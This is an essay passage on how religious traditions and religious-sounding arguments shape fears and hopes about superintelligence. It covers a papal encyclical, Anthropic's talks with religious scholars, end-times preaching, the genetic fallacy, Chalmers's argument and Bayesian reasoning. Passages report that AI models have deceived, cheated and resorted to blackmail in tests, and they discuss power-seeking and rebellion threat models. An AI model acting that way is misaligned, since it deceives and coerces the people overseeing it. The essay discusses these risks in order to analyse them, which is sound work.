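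The Vatican had compared AI with an idol a year earlier, in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI at least seems to speak, which could make it more seductive than a statue. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humans made it. Geraci would agree that some people treat AI religiously, but he sees this as continuing an old religious tradition, while the Vatican sees it as breaking the first commandment.

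When Pope Leo presented his encyclical on May 25, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed", but he doesn't ask Catholics to reject it. Scientific American explains that he wants to free AI from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He was criticising people who hold power through technology, but the principle would also apply to a machine that ruled because it was cleverer than everyone else.

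On October 30 he addressed AI researchers at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports the main points of the speech:

- The future of AI "is not pre-determined", and people have a responsibility to guide it and sometimes to reject it.
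- Machines are "tools, not persons".
- Humans must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.
- The technology must serve the common good.
- The world needs shared standards, independent oversight and ways to hold developers to account.

According to the Associated Press's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, Pope Leo called the need for institutions the "most urgent" challenge facing the AI race. He said the ethical principles are already known but the institutions are missing.

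His first point is that building superintelligence is a choice, as building the Tower of Babel was. This separates him from Kurzweil, who thinks the trend in computing will continue whatever people do, and from those who read Revelation as a fixed timetable.

Leo's examples of danger were mostly about present technology. Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in a Catholic newsletter that campaigns for the pope's views, quotes his warning that a person on a military target list or in a border-control database could become "a mere data point". Others at the meeting spoke of extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone on Earth, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен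 интелект*, a Bulgarian report based on a Vatican press release.

A Catholic can accept both Russell's warning and Leo's teaching. Leo denies that machines have experiences, bodies or feelings, but a machine doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal that happens to be fatal to people. As 24 Chasa notes, Leo also writes in the encyclical that the Church does not claim the final word on many concrete questions and encourages honest debate among experts.

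Leo's argument against giving machines legal personhood doesn't depend on religious belief either. He said it would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". Letters from Leo connects this with Megan Garcia, a Florida mother he met in November 2025, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. If the law treated the chatbot as a person, the company could blame the chatbot.

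### Anthropic's approach to the Vatican

Leo's denial that machines have experiences led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot. Since autumn 2025 Anthropic had held private meetings with religious scholars, many of whom signed nondisclosure agreements. NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic* lists Catholic, Jewish, Sikh, Hindu and evangelical participants. One of them, the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda, has said publicly that the discussions he joined were about ethics and Claude's training. Another participant told *Scientific American* that Anthropic's staff had said of such questions, "We can't answer them on our own."

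The company also wanted the scholars to consider whether its models might be conscious or have moral status, as Elizabeth Dias reported in *The New York Times* on September 29, 2026. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, so that someone can wrong it.

*NYT*, a second article in the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, summarises what Dias found. Vatican officials invited Anthropic to the launch of the encyclical because the company seemed to put ethics first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined, and Christopher Olah went in his place. Olah, a co-founder who studies what happens inside AI models, grew up evangelical and later left Christianity. A few days before the launch, he proposed that Anthropic withdraw after reading an advance copy in which Leo denied that AI systems have experiences or a moral conscience. Two participants told Dias that Olah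 and his team then privately pressed the pope's advisers to take the possibility of conscious machines seriously. Leo kept the denial, which is in paragraph 99. Olah took part anyway because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch*.

In his speech at the Vatican, Olah said that his team keeps finding "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he didn't know what this meant. A state that functionally mirrors fear could affect a model's behaviour the way fear affects a person's without the model feeling anything. Leo denies that machines feel, and Olah left the question open, so they disagreed less than it might appear. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope thanked Olah and accepted his invitation "to walk together,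 to listen and to speak".

Journalists describe Anthropic's request in different ways. Higgins writes that the company lobbied the Vatican to change its views. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, reports only that Olah tried to persuade the advisers to take the idea more seriously. Berkowitz's account is closer to what Dias's sources told her. Still, an author's advisers could easily take an objection from someone who has just read the text, days before its publication, as a request to change it.

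Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Within days of the launch Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on June 1 it filed confidentially to go public. Anna Rowlands, a Durham University professor of Catholic social thought who sat on the launch panel, wrote that some people welcomed Anthropic's presence as serious engagement, while others feared the Vatican was being naive about corporate influence. Investors probably had better reasons to put in that much money than a speech in Rome. Olah also risked offending his hosts over a doctrine that mattered little to Anthropic's customers, which suggests he cared about the question itself.

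Sam Altman joined in on October 3, writing on X that he was "very uncomfortable" with people who "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models", which he called "a real safety issue". He named no company, but reporters took him to mean Anthropic. Jon Barron, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had complained that fellow researchers kept trying to raise the moral standing of software, and hoped the rest of "Team Meatbag" would reject the idea.

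Altman objected to people obeying a model, whereas Anthropic asked whether people might owe something to one. People can care about a being's suffering without obeying it. But the two attitudes could go together, since a user who believes a chatbot has a deep inner life may trust it more and be less willing to let anyone switch it off. Altman also competes with Anthropic, and in 2013 he wrote on his blog that the most successful founders set out to create "something closer to a religion".

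Some of Olah's ideas borrow directly from religion. Dias reported that Olah had considered having models practise something like Catholic confession, so that admitting mistakes would improve their later behaviour. For a Catholic who accepts paragraph 99, confession by a model makes no sense, because a machine without a conscience cannot sin.

Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America, took longer to decide. He began a long correspondence with Olah as a sceptic, came away with "more questions than answers", and settled on a firm no after talking to colleagues. The newsletter's author, who knows Camosy, adds that a conscious machine would be a moral agent, so it could be blamed for a missile strike instead of the people who used it. But consciousness alone doesn't make anyone blameworthy. Animals are conscious, yet we don't hold them responsible for their actions.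 Leo's argument is stronger because it is about legal personhood, and the law can hold a legal person liable.

### The end times in American churches

Revelation 13 suits AI better than anything in Genesis. In it, a "beast" rules the world, and a second beast makes an image of it that can speak. Those who refuse to worship the image are killed, and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. Earlier preachers saw the mark in Social Security numbers, barcodes and microchips.

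Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and explained how useful AI surveillance would be to the powers in Revelation. He preached about AI because people kept asking him about it. He told Higgins that in about fifty years of preaching he had never heard people more anxious about anything, including wars and the economy.

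Hutchinson isn't afraid for himself because he expects the Rapture to take him away before the tribulation begins. He says that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me, but it bothers me for the other people that aren't ready". He also hopes that AI will cure diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that the United States should not slow down and let China get ahead. Secular people who expect extinction usually do want a slowdown. If God has already settled how history ends, a pause in AI development cannot change that ending, and a pastor's job is to prepare souls.

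He also noticed that forecasts of doom from outside the church make people say that "the preacher must have been right". Geraci argues that religious stories influenced people who write about technology. In Orangeburg the influence also runs the other way, because engineers' warnings confirm for believers a reading of scripture they have long held. One sermon can't show how common this is, and surveys of churchgoers are a better guide.

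Many evangelical leaders approach AI as a matter of public policy. The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, two months after the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on it. Walter Kim, the association's president, told Higgins that the technology raises large social issues and the question "what does it mean to be human?" His question is much closer to Leo's concern than to Hutchinson's timetable, and a policy statement would make little sense if nobody could influence the outcome. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, expects churches to matter politically because they give frightened people a way to argue for their vision of the common good.

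### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, also connects AI with the Antichrist, but he suspects the people who want to restrain AI. He made this argument in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat and in private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. In his view, the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering to prevent it. People frightened enough of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government able to stop dangerous research, and that government would be the tyranny the Bible foretells. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure. He was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

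Part of this argument does not depend on scripture. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would require inspectors, surveillance and some way to punish governments that cheated, and a ruler could abuse all of these. Bostrom himself has written that protecting against some future technologies might require monitoring everyone.

The biblical part of Thiel's argument is weaker. He relies on Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which sudden destruction comes while people are saying "peace and safety". Paul was describing complacent people who expect no danger, but Yudkowsky tells everyone that they are about to die. The verse fits an executive who promises that all will be well at least as closely as it fits Yudkowsky. And if a promise of safety is a sign of the Antichrist, people would have to distrust anyone who offered to prevent a disaster, even a real one.

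Thiel also has money at stake as an AI investor. Douthat suggested to him that an Antichrist might find Palantir's tools useful, but Thiel did not accept this. Hutchinson, who worries about surveillance, would presumably see Douthat's point.

According to Letters from Leo, Thiel also attacked the pope, saying at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026 that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists". Under Thiel's theory, people should fear proposals like Leo's call for international institutions. But Leo asked for independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions about AI, which would limit a world ruler's power too.

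### Believers who hope for transcendence

A few believers share much of Kurzweil's hope and see no conflict with their faith. Mormon doctrine makes this easier for members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught in 1844 that God was once a man and that humans can become like God. The association's members affirm that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for humans to become like him, and for bringing about immortality and the resurrection.

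Lincoln Cannon, one of its founders, defends the belief with his New God Argument. If humanity will survive, become superhuman and create many worlds like the one it came from, then ours is more likely to be one of the created worlds than the original, so superhuman beings probably made it. Cannon adds that these beings are probably kinder than humans, because a civilisation with that much destructive power and no more compassion than ours would have destroyed itself. He concludes that anyone who trusts in humanity's future ought to believe in a God.

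The argument resembles Bostrom's suggestion that people may be living in a computer simulation. The step about compassion is the most doubtful. A civilisation of rivals might need kindness to survive, but a single superintelligence with no rivals would not, and this is the case people who fear AI have in mind.

The Christian Transhumanist Association, which began in 2014, makes more modest claims. Its members affirm that God is transforming and renewing creation, and that Christ calls people to take part by working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. Few churchgoers would object to most of that. Leo told Catholic technologists in November 2025 that innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation". Marc Andreessen replied to him with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. Leo and the Christian transhumanists mainly disagree about how far people may take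 part in creation and whether technology should try to overcome death.

Members of both associations openly acknowledge the religious inheritance that Geraci had to infer in Moravec and Kurzweil.

### Russell Johnson on fear as a form of faith

Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago Divinity School, objects to the fear of superintelligence rather than the hope. In *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (2026), he describes warnings of extinction as "a faith in technology disguised as fear of it".

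The version of Johnson's essay that Religion News Service published begins with a short story by Arthur C. Clarke, in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. In the story, one researcher predicts with "a certain grim satisfaction" that the new mind will break things. The philosopher Jerry Walls used the same words about Christians who see their prophecies of the end apparently coming true. Johnson explains that such believers take comfort from speculating about the end, because the end shows God's power and they are on God's side. He thinks warnings about AI can comfort the people who build it in the same way, since they are close to the greatest power in the world.

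Johnson also notices that both kinds of prophecy are conditional. The faithful will escape if they repent, and humanity will escape if engineers align AI with human values. So the fear becomes a reason to spend more money on AI. Johnson cites a Super Bowl advertisement for Amazon's Alexa+ in which the assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. Amazon apparently believed this would help sell the product. He compares this with François Truffaut's remark that anti-war films end up glorifying war. He says of AI's promoters, paraphrasing the Book of Job, that "though it slays us, we will trust in it".

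Someone who fears superintelligence for secular reasons could accept much of this. Johnson's description fits OpenAI's founders, who responded to their fear of AI by building it. He is also right that vivid disaster stories can make a technology seem inevitable, which is a practical problem for people who want to stop it.

But his description doesn't fit those who want a halt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title implies that people can be safe only if no one builds the machine. Johnson agrees with the writer Adam Becker, who sees even this book as part of a "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation". He compares its gloomy message with Jonah's, which only made the listeners more devoted. Yet the people of Nineveh became devoted to the God who sent the warning and gave up what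 they had been doing, so the comparison would hold only if AI companies read the book and stopped.

Johnson's case also depends on two meanings of faith, belief that something exists and trust in it. Christian theology has long distinguished the two, and the New Testament letter of James says that even demons believe in God, and shudder. People who fear superintelligence believe that it would be enormously powerful, but they don't trust it. A secular worrier could use this distinction against Johnson, since only someone who expects the machine to save people has faith in it in the Christian sense. Many people who fear superintelligence do expect this, provided that engineers can first make it safe, so Johnson's charge is fair in their case.

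Johnson, like Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in their book *The AI Con*, recommends that people ignore predictions of both utopia and catastrophe and focus on what AI is already doing to jobs, information and the environment. But people have no reason to choose between worrying about present harm and worrying about future harm. Leo, for example, met a mother whose son had died after talking to a chatbot, and a year later he met scientists who fear that AI will kill everyone.

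## The view that resemblance to religion proves nothing about AI

People who take superintelligence seriously answer these comparisons by saying that the Book of Revelation can't help anyone find out whether engineers will build a machine that far exceeds human intelligence.

Critics sometimes mix the comparison to religion with their other reasons for doubt. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revives a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who calls the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could have more and more of, since even Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. That argument is a reason for doubt whether or not the fear resembles religion, while the label "Religion 2.0" is one only if beliefs that look religious are false more often than other beliefs.

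Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky of confusing a human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". Perhaps he does, but he could still be right about the danger of AI.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating an account of where a belief came from as an account of whether it is justified. "Genetic" here comes from "genesis", meaning origin. In *Genetic Fallacy*, Erol credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel.

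*The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives two stock examples. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but so many experiments now support it that it wouldn't matter if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist or the Bible. The other example is the claim that "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars." People had told stories about angels for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, but those stories had no bearing on whether it could fly.

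Yudkowsky, whom critics accuse of founding a religion, has an interest in this conclusion, but he grants them that origins are often good evidence. For example, people trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program chooses moves, although they can't check the calculation themselves. He adopts a suggestion from Hal Finney, a commenter, to call the sensible use of origins the "genetic heuristic". He says an idea's origin is irrelevant when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is for benzene, but that people otherwise need to consider the source.

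The case that superintelligence will kill everyone, unlike the case for the benzene ring, relies largely on reasoning about a machine that nobody has built. By Yudkowsky's own rule, a reader may therefore ask where the idea came from and trust it less if the source is poor. But he also says that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them, so the reader still has to consider those arguments.

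Another of his rules is to be extremely suspicious of any belief that came from a source one has since rejected. Someone who grew up expecting the Rapture, stopped believing in God and now expects the Singularity has good reason to recheck her arguments. The rule also applies to Yudkowsky himself, who in 1996 forecast a Singularity partly from trends in computer hardware. He later gave up that argument, as Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity*, but still expected an intelligence explosion. The other arguments he has since given for it may be good, though he warns in the essay containing this rule that people tend to find support everywhere for an idea they already have.

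### Calling things religions

On an earlier blog, Scott Alexander objected to claims that environmentalism, liberalism, capitalism, transhumanism and Apple were all religions. In *Is Everything A Religion?*, Alexander (2015) looked for religious features in the least religious things he could think of. He found that medicine has priests in white robes, taboos such as smoking and a yearly ritual, the check-up. Even the advice not to step in front of buses has a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways and a terrible punishment for sinners, but buses are still dangerous.

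Alexander doesn't think every such comparison is empty. He can imagine someone building a whole life around environmentalism, including friends and art, but not around gun control. He would call the more absorbing kind of cause a culture or a community. He also admits that these communities have a serious fault, because members may take evidence against a shared belief as an attack on who they are. This could make a community slow to notice a mistake, whether its members expect superintelligence or have staked their reputations on AI being a fad.

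He objects to the word "religion" because it suggests blind faith and magical thinking without anyone having to show that either is present. He calls this the Worst Argument in the World, which means putting something in a category with a bad reputation and relying on that reputation to discredit it.

The joke about buses doesn't refute Geraci's parallels, which are much more specific. They include a promise to raise the dead, which has no counterpart in road safety. But Geraci's thesis is about history. He could be entirely right about where Kurzweil found his story without knowing whether computers will ever be smarter than people.

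### Chalmers's argument in three steps

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought that academics had neglected the Singularity, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. He regarded this as a shame. His remedy was to take I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and set it out in steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. In simplified form, the steps are:

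1. Before long, there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step holds only if nothing interferes, such as a disaster, a ban or a loss of interest in building the machines. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

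Chalmers supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, since its parts obey physical laws. He holds that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely, and that the copy would behave as intelligently as the original. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that produced superintelligent results would change the world whether or not it had an inner life. This lets him set aside the philosopher John Searle's argument that such a copy might behave like a person and still understand nothing. For the same reason, Pope Leo's denial that machines have experiences doesn't refute any of the three steps. Someone could still reject the first step by holding that the mind is partly non-physical and that no machine could reproduce the non-physical part.

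With his remark about the cat, Cegłowski challenges an assumption behind the whole argument, that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Chalmers makes this assumption openly and admits that it could be questioned. By contrast, a critic who says "This sounds like the Rapture" has not disputed any step of the argument and still has to choose one to dispute.

The third step is the most vulnerable. It assumes that a cleverer designer can always make a much cleverer machine, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress would then level off. Even a sound argument would establish only that superintelligence is coming. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results, and his three steps give no reason to think either more likely. Anyone who expects uploaded minds to live forever, or the dead to return, needs further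 arguments.

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right software. He still put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than half. Progress since then has been much faster than he expected. His paper drew 26 contributions from other scholars, and he wrote a second paper to answer them.

### Amodei's warning to his own side

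Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI could destroy humanity, but he criticizes people who think about the danger in a "quasi-religious way". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. He says they sounded like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and a backlash followed. In a footnote, he makes the same criticism of people who treat the benefits of AI as a prophecy of salvation.

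Amodei separates how people hold a belief from what they believe, which most of the critics don't do. He also rejects the strongest forms of the fear for reasons unrelated to how people hold them. According to one common argument, power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that learns to achieve many different goals will inevitably learn to seek power and eventually take it from people. Amodei thinks those who rely on this argument mistake a vague claim about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that an AI pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models learn a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from human writing.

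He still thinks disaster is a real possibility, even without a theory of why it must happen. His reasons are that models have already deceived people, cheated and resorted to blackmail in tests, and that he expects some of their odd behaviour to be both persistent and destructive.

In one of his examples, Amodei notes that AI models train on vast amounts of fiction, including many stories in which machines rebel. He suggests that a model might learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, and rebel because of them. In that case, a critic who traced the fear of AI to *The Terminator* would be correct about its origin, but to dismiss the fear on those grounds would be more than the usual genetic fallacy, because the stories behind the fear would also be part of the danger.

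Amodei doesn't always follow his own advice. He describes the coming of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" that will test the human species. He also writes that its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, or perhaps once they controlled fire. Geraci found this kind of certainty in Kurzweil. The belief also suits Amodei's commercial interests, since he sells AI, but he gives an ordinary political reason for it, which is that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on.

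In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei is striking down anyone who speaks too plainly or says things that seem too weird. Amodei's passage invites this objection because it names nobody. A reader can't tell whether he means excitable social media accounts or serious people who want to halt AI development, and the word "quasi-religious" discredits both.

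### Predicted ends of the world have always failed

The critics' best argument relies on a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new case is. If every earlier prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, the next one probably is too. This argument doesn't depend on any theory about where the fear came from.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* made this argument in April 2026. Within living memory, people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and it is still here. The article concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It grants that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, but finds the number of predictions suspicious in itself.

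The history in the Palladium article is a problem for the religious explanation of the fear. If people inherited the idea of a technological doomsday from Christianity, one would expect it to appear early, when more people believed in Revelation. The article finds no such fear among the public during the Industrial Revolution. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but hardly anyone else did. The fear that technology would destroy civilisation took hold suddenly after the First World War, when people had seen what machine guns could do. T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining whom the article quotes, used biblical language to express a fear that came from the war. He warned in 1932 that metal weapons might ruin mankind, and within a few lines he brought in Nineveh, Daniel and the Gadarene swine.

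*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the record more carefully. It argues that nobody should believe a group that predicts the end of the world unless the group can show how it differs from all the others and why the difference makes it more trustworthy. Climate scientists pass this test because their models have made predictions that came true. All 17 of the older models in one assessment correctly projected warming, and 10 of them got the rate about right. Evangelical prophets fail, and the essay puts AI researchers closer to them because the researchers had been promising thinking machines since the 1950s and disappointing their funders.

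The test is good, but its result for AI is out of date. AI systems now do much of what researchers had promised, and Amodei can point to a decade in which models have improved predictably as companies trained them with more computing power. Forecasters of AI's abilities therefore have a respectable record, but no one has a record of forecasting what a superintelligence would do to people, because none has existed.

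The two pieces also disagree about climate change. Palladium counts it among the doomsdays that failed to arrive, while the student uses it as the model of a warning that deserves belief. People have to choose which past cases to compare AI with, and much of their conclusion depends on that choice. Someone who groups AI with prophecies of the Rapture will dismiss the danger. But a mind more capable than its makers could equally be compared to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico, a small force with better weapons that helped to destroy an empire, and cases of that kind include many disasters.

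Some of the predictions on Palladium's list may not have failed. The article credits people who foresaw, after the First World War, that air forces would bomb whole cities, although civilisation survived. Nuclear war hasn't happened, but it still could, and fear of it may be one reason governments have avoided it. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions both Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology and his book's examples of real dangers that people ignored, such as leaded petrol, and concludes that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

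### Nobody can record a correct forecast of extinction

Any record of how forecasts of human extinction turned out can contain only failures, because nobody would be alive to read it if one had been right.

If a thousand worlds each faced ten threats of extinction, one after another, and each threat had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, about 349 worlds would survive all ten. If each threat had only a 0.1 percent chance, about 990 would survive. Historians in the surviving worlds would see the same record of ten warnings and ten false alarms whether the threats had been large or small, and they might well attribute the warnings to a human appetite for doom.

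Philosophers disagree about what the historian should conclude. On one view, being alive is evidence that her world is safe. If she first thought her world was as likely to be dangerous as safe, she should notice that 990 of the 1,339 survivors are in safe worlds, and put the chance that hers is safe at 74 percent. The record then counts as much as any other record would. On another view, she couldn't have found herself in a dead world, so the record is no evidence that hers is safe. Even on the first view, which suits Palladium better, ten false alarms are weaker evidence than they seem.

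The defence that no one would survive to record a correct prediction works only for extinction. Most of the disasters on Palladium's list, such as mass starvation, would have left millions of witnesses, so their failure to happen counts as full evidence against such predictions. People would also have noticed if the dead had risen or Christ had begun his thousand-year reign. The record of failed predictions is therefore much stronger evidence against Kurzweil's future than against Yudkowsky's, although critics usually use it against the fear of AI.

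The defence also creates a problem for those who use it. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine and still thinks he only got the dates wrong. It asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong if nothing had happened. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, consider the book he wrote with Nate Soares functionally impossible to prove wrong. They are not neutral, since they begin by saying that their critics accuse their work of being likely to destroy the world. But their request, like that of Pessimists Archive, is reasonable. If nobody can check the final event, those who predict it need to name things people can check along the way.

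### How much the likeness should count

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief in response to new evidence. Thomas Bayes, who devised an early form of it, was a clergyman. His friend Richard Price, a minister who published the work after Bayes died, hoped it would help prove the existence of God. Statisticians have since used the rule whatever their religious beliefs.

Suppose a woman thinks a forecast about superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being true, and then notices how religious it sounds. Out of 1,000 forecasts like it, 100 would be true and 900 false. If 95 percent of the false ones and 80 percent of the true ones sound religious, that makes 855 false forecasts and 80 true ones. The true ones are 8.6 percent of these 935 forecasts, so noticing the resemblance should barely change her opinion. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has counted real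 forecasts in this way.

If only 20 percent of the true forecasts sound religious, then 20 of the 875 forecasts that sound religious are true, and her estimate falls from 10 percent to 2.3 percent.

| Share of true forecasts that sound religious | All forecasts that sound religious, out of 1,000 | True ones among them | Chance that a religious-sounding forecast is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 95 | 10% |
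| 80% | 935 | 80 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |

The rows differ only in the left-hand column, the share of true forecasts that sound religious, and the two sides disagree about that share. Both can accept that most false forecasts of this kind sound religious, but the critics also need true ones to sound different. A higher starting probability wouldn't settle the disagreement. Someone who began at 50 percent would end at 46 percent if true forecasts sounded religious 80 percent of the time, and at 17 percent if they did so 20 percent of the time.

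If a machine far cleverer than people really were coming, and could either cure every disease or kill everyone, a sober description of it would sound like prophecy. An accurate account of a nuclear war also resembles Revelation, with its fire from the sky and darkened sun, and nuclear weapons are real.

But this argument works only for the bare forecast that machines will surpass people. A true account of future computers would have little reason to mention the return of Kurzweil's father, or a universe destined to fill with intelligence. If an account includes these things, they more likely came from the religious story, so a low share is fair for them. It makes sense to judge each claim separately. The resemblance to religion should then count heavily against the hope of resurrection, but very little against the forecast.

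A critic also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose he gives an AI forecast a starting probability of only 10 percent because past prophecies failed. He has already used the forecast's likeness to religion to choose prophecies as the comparison, so he should not lower the figure again because the forecast sounds like a prophecy.

### Evidence about the machines

Research on AI can change the estimate far more than any comparison with religion can. In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei cites METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR had assessed that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most recent model, could do about four human hours of work with 50 percent reliability. Testers can compare that figure with those for earlier and later models, and so find out whether a forecast that it will keep rising is wrong.

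Amodei also makes a claim that bears on the third of Chalmers's steps, in which machines help to make better machines. He writes that AI now produces much of the code at Anthropic and is already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He thinks models may be only one or two years from building their successors on their own. He has an interest in saying so, and METR's figure for the length of tasks doesn't confirm it. Even if he is right about the speed, that doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would harm anyone. But researchers can measure how fast models improve, unlike the destiny of the universe.

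The evidence on the other side concerns the quality of the arguments. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied what academic writers take for granted when they discuss existential risk from AI. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject left 81 peer-reviewed publications, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

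Bareis and colleagues criticise many of the papers for defining AI by comparing it with humans, as if the two were rivals in a contest, and for inferring general ability from success at games and tests. A considerable share bring in consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine could acquire either, some with what Bareis and colleagues call "almost messianic confidence". Other papers put exact figures on events that nobody knows how to predict, which Bareis and colleagues think makes a guess look like a measurement. One, for example, suggests that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent.

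Their most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers mention the things AI development needs, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception. He argues that research is becoming less productive and that hardware is running into physical limits, so the growth that an intelligence explosion requires may never come. Thorstad and Amodei disagree about whether each advance in AI makes the next one easier or harder, which is a measurable question that has nothing to do with religion.

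Bareis and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the feared futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible ones. A review can show that a claim is badly argued, but the claim may still be true. Some of the missing or faulty premises matter less than they suggest. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, as Chalmers's behavioural definition makes clear, so the papers that rely on sentience could drop it and keep their warnings. The sample is also limited to two databases and ends in 2024. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere, and defenders do too. A review of journal articles would not have included Amodei's essay, for example, which discusses chip exports, corporate competition and the balance between states at length.

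The review ends with questions that a reader can put to any forecast of this kind. They include whether the author expects progress to be steady or exponential, what would count as proof that humans had lost control, and who owns the machines. Another is whether the author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. This is Finney's genetic heuristic again, and it is fair so long as the reader goes on to ask the other questions.

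## Do religious people and religious countries fear AI more?

A forecaster's religion doesn't determine whether a forecast about superintelligence is true, but religion could affect who believes it. Competing explanations for the fear of AI differ on who would fear it most, so surveys can help us choose between them.

If Geraci is right that the story of superintelligence comes from Revelation, the people who know Revelation best might find it easiest to believe, and evangelicals would worry more than atheists. But Geraci mostly studied writers who rejected God and took the story from the surrounding culture, so comparing countries with and without a Christian past is a fairer test. The substitution thesis predicts that unbelievers will worry more than believers, because beliefs about AI take the place of the religion they lack. If films, headlines and company promotion produce the fear,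 churchgoing should make little difference among people of similar age and education who follow the same news. If believers judge AI by their own teachings, devout people should object to it on religious grounds, whether or not they expect it to kill anyone.

Hardly any of the surveys ask about superintelligence. Most ask about "AI", so someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot and someone who expects human extinction both count as worried.

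### People who expect the world to end

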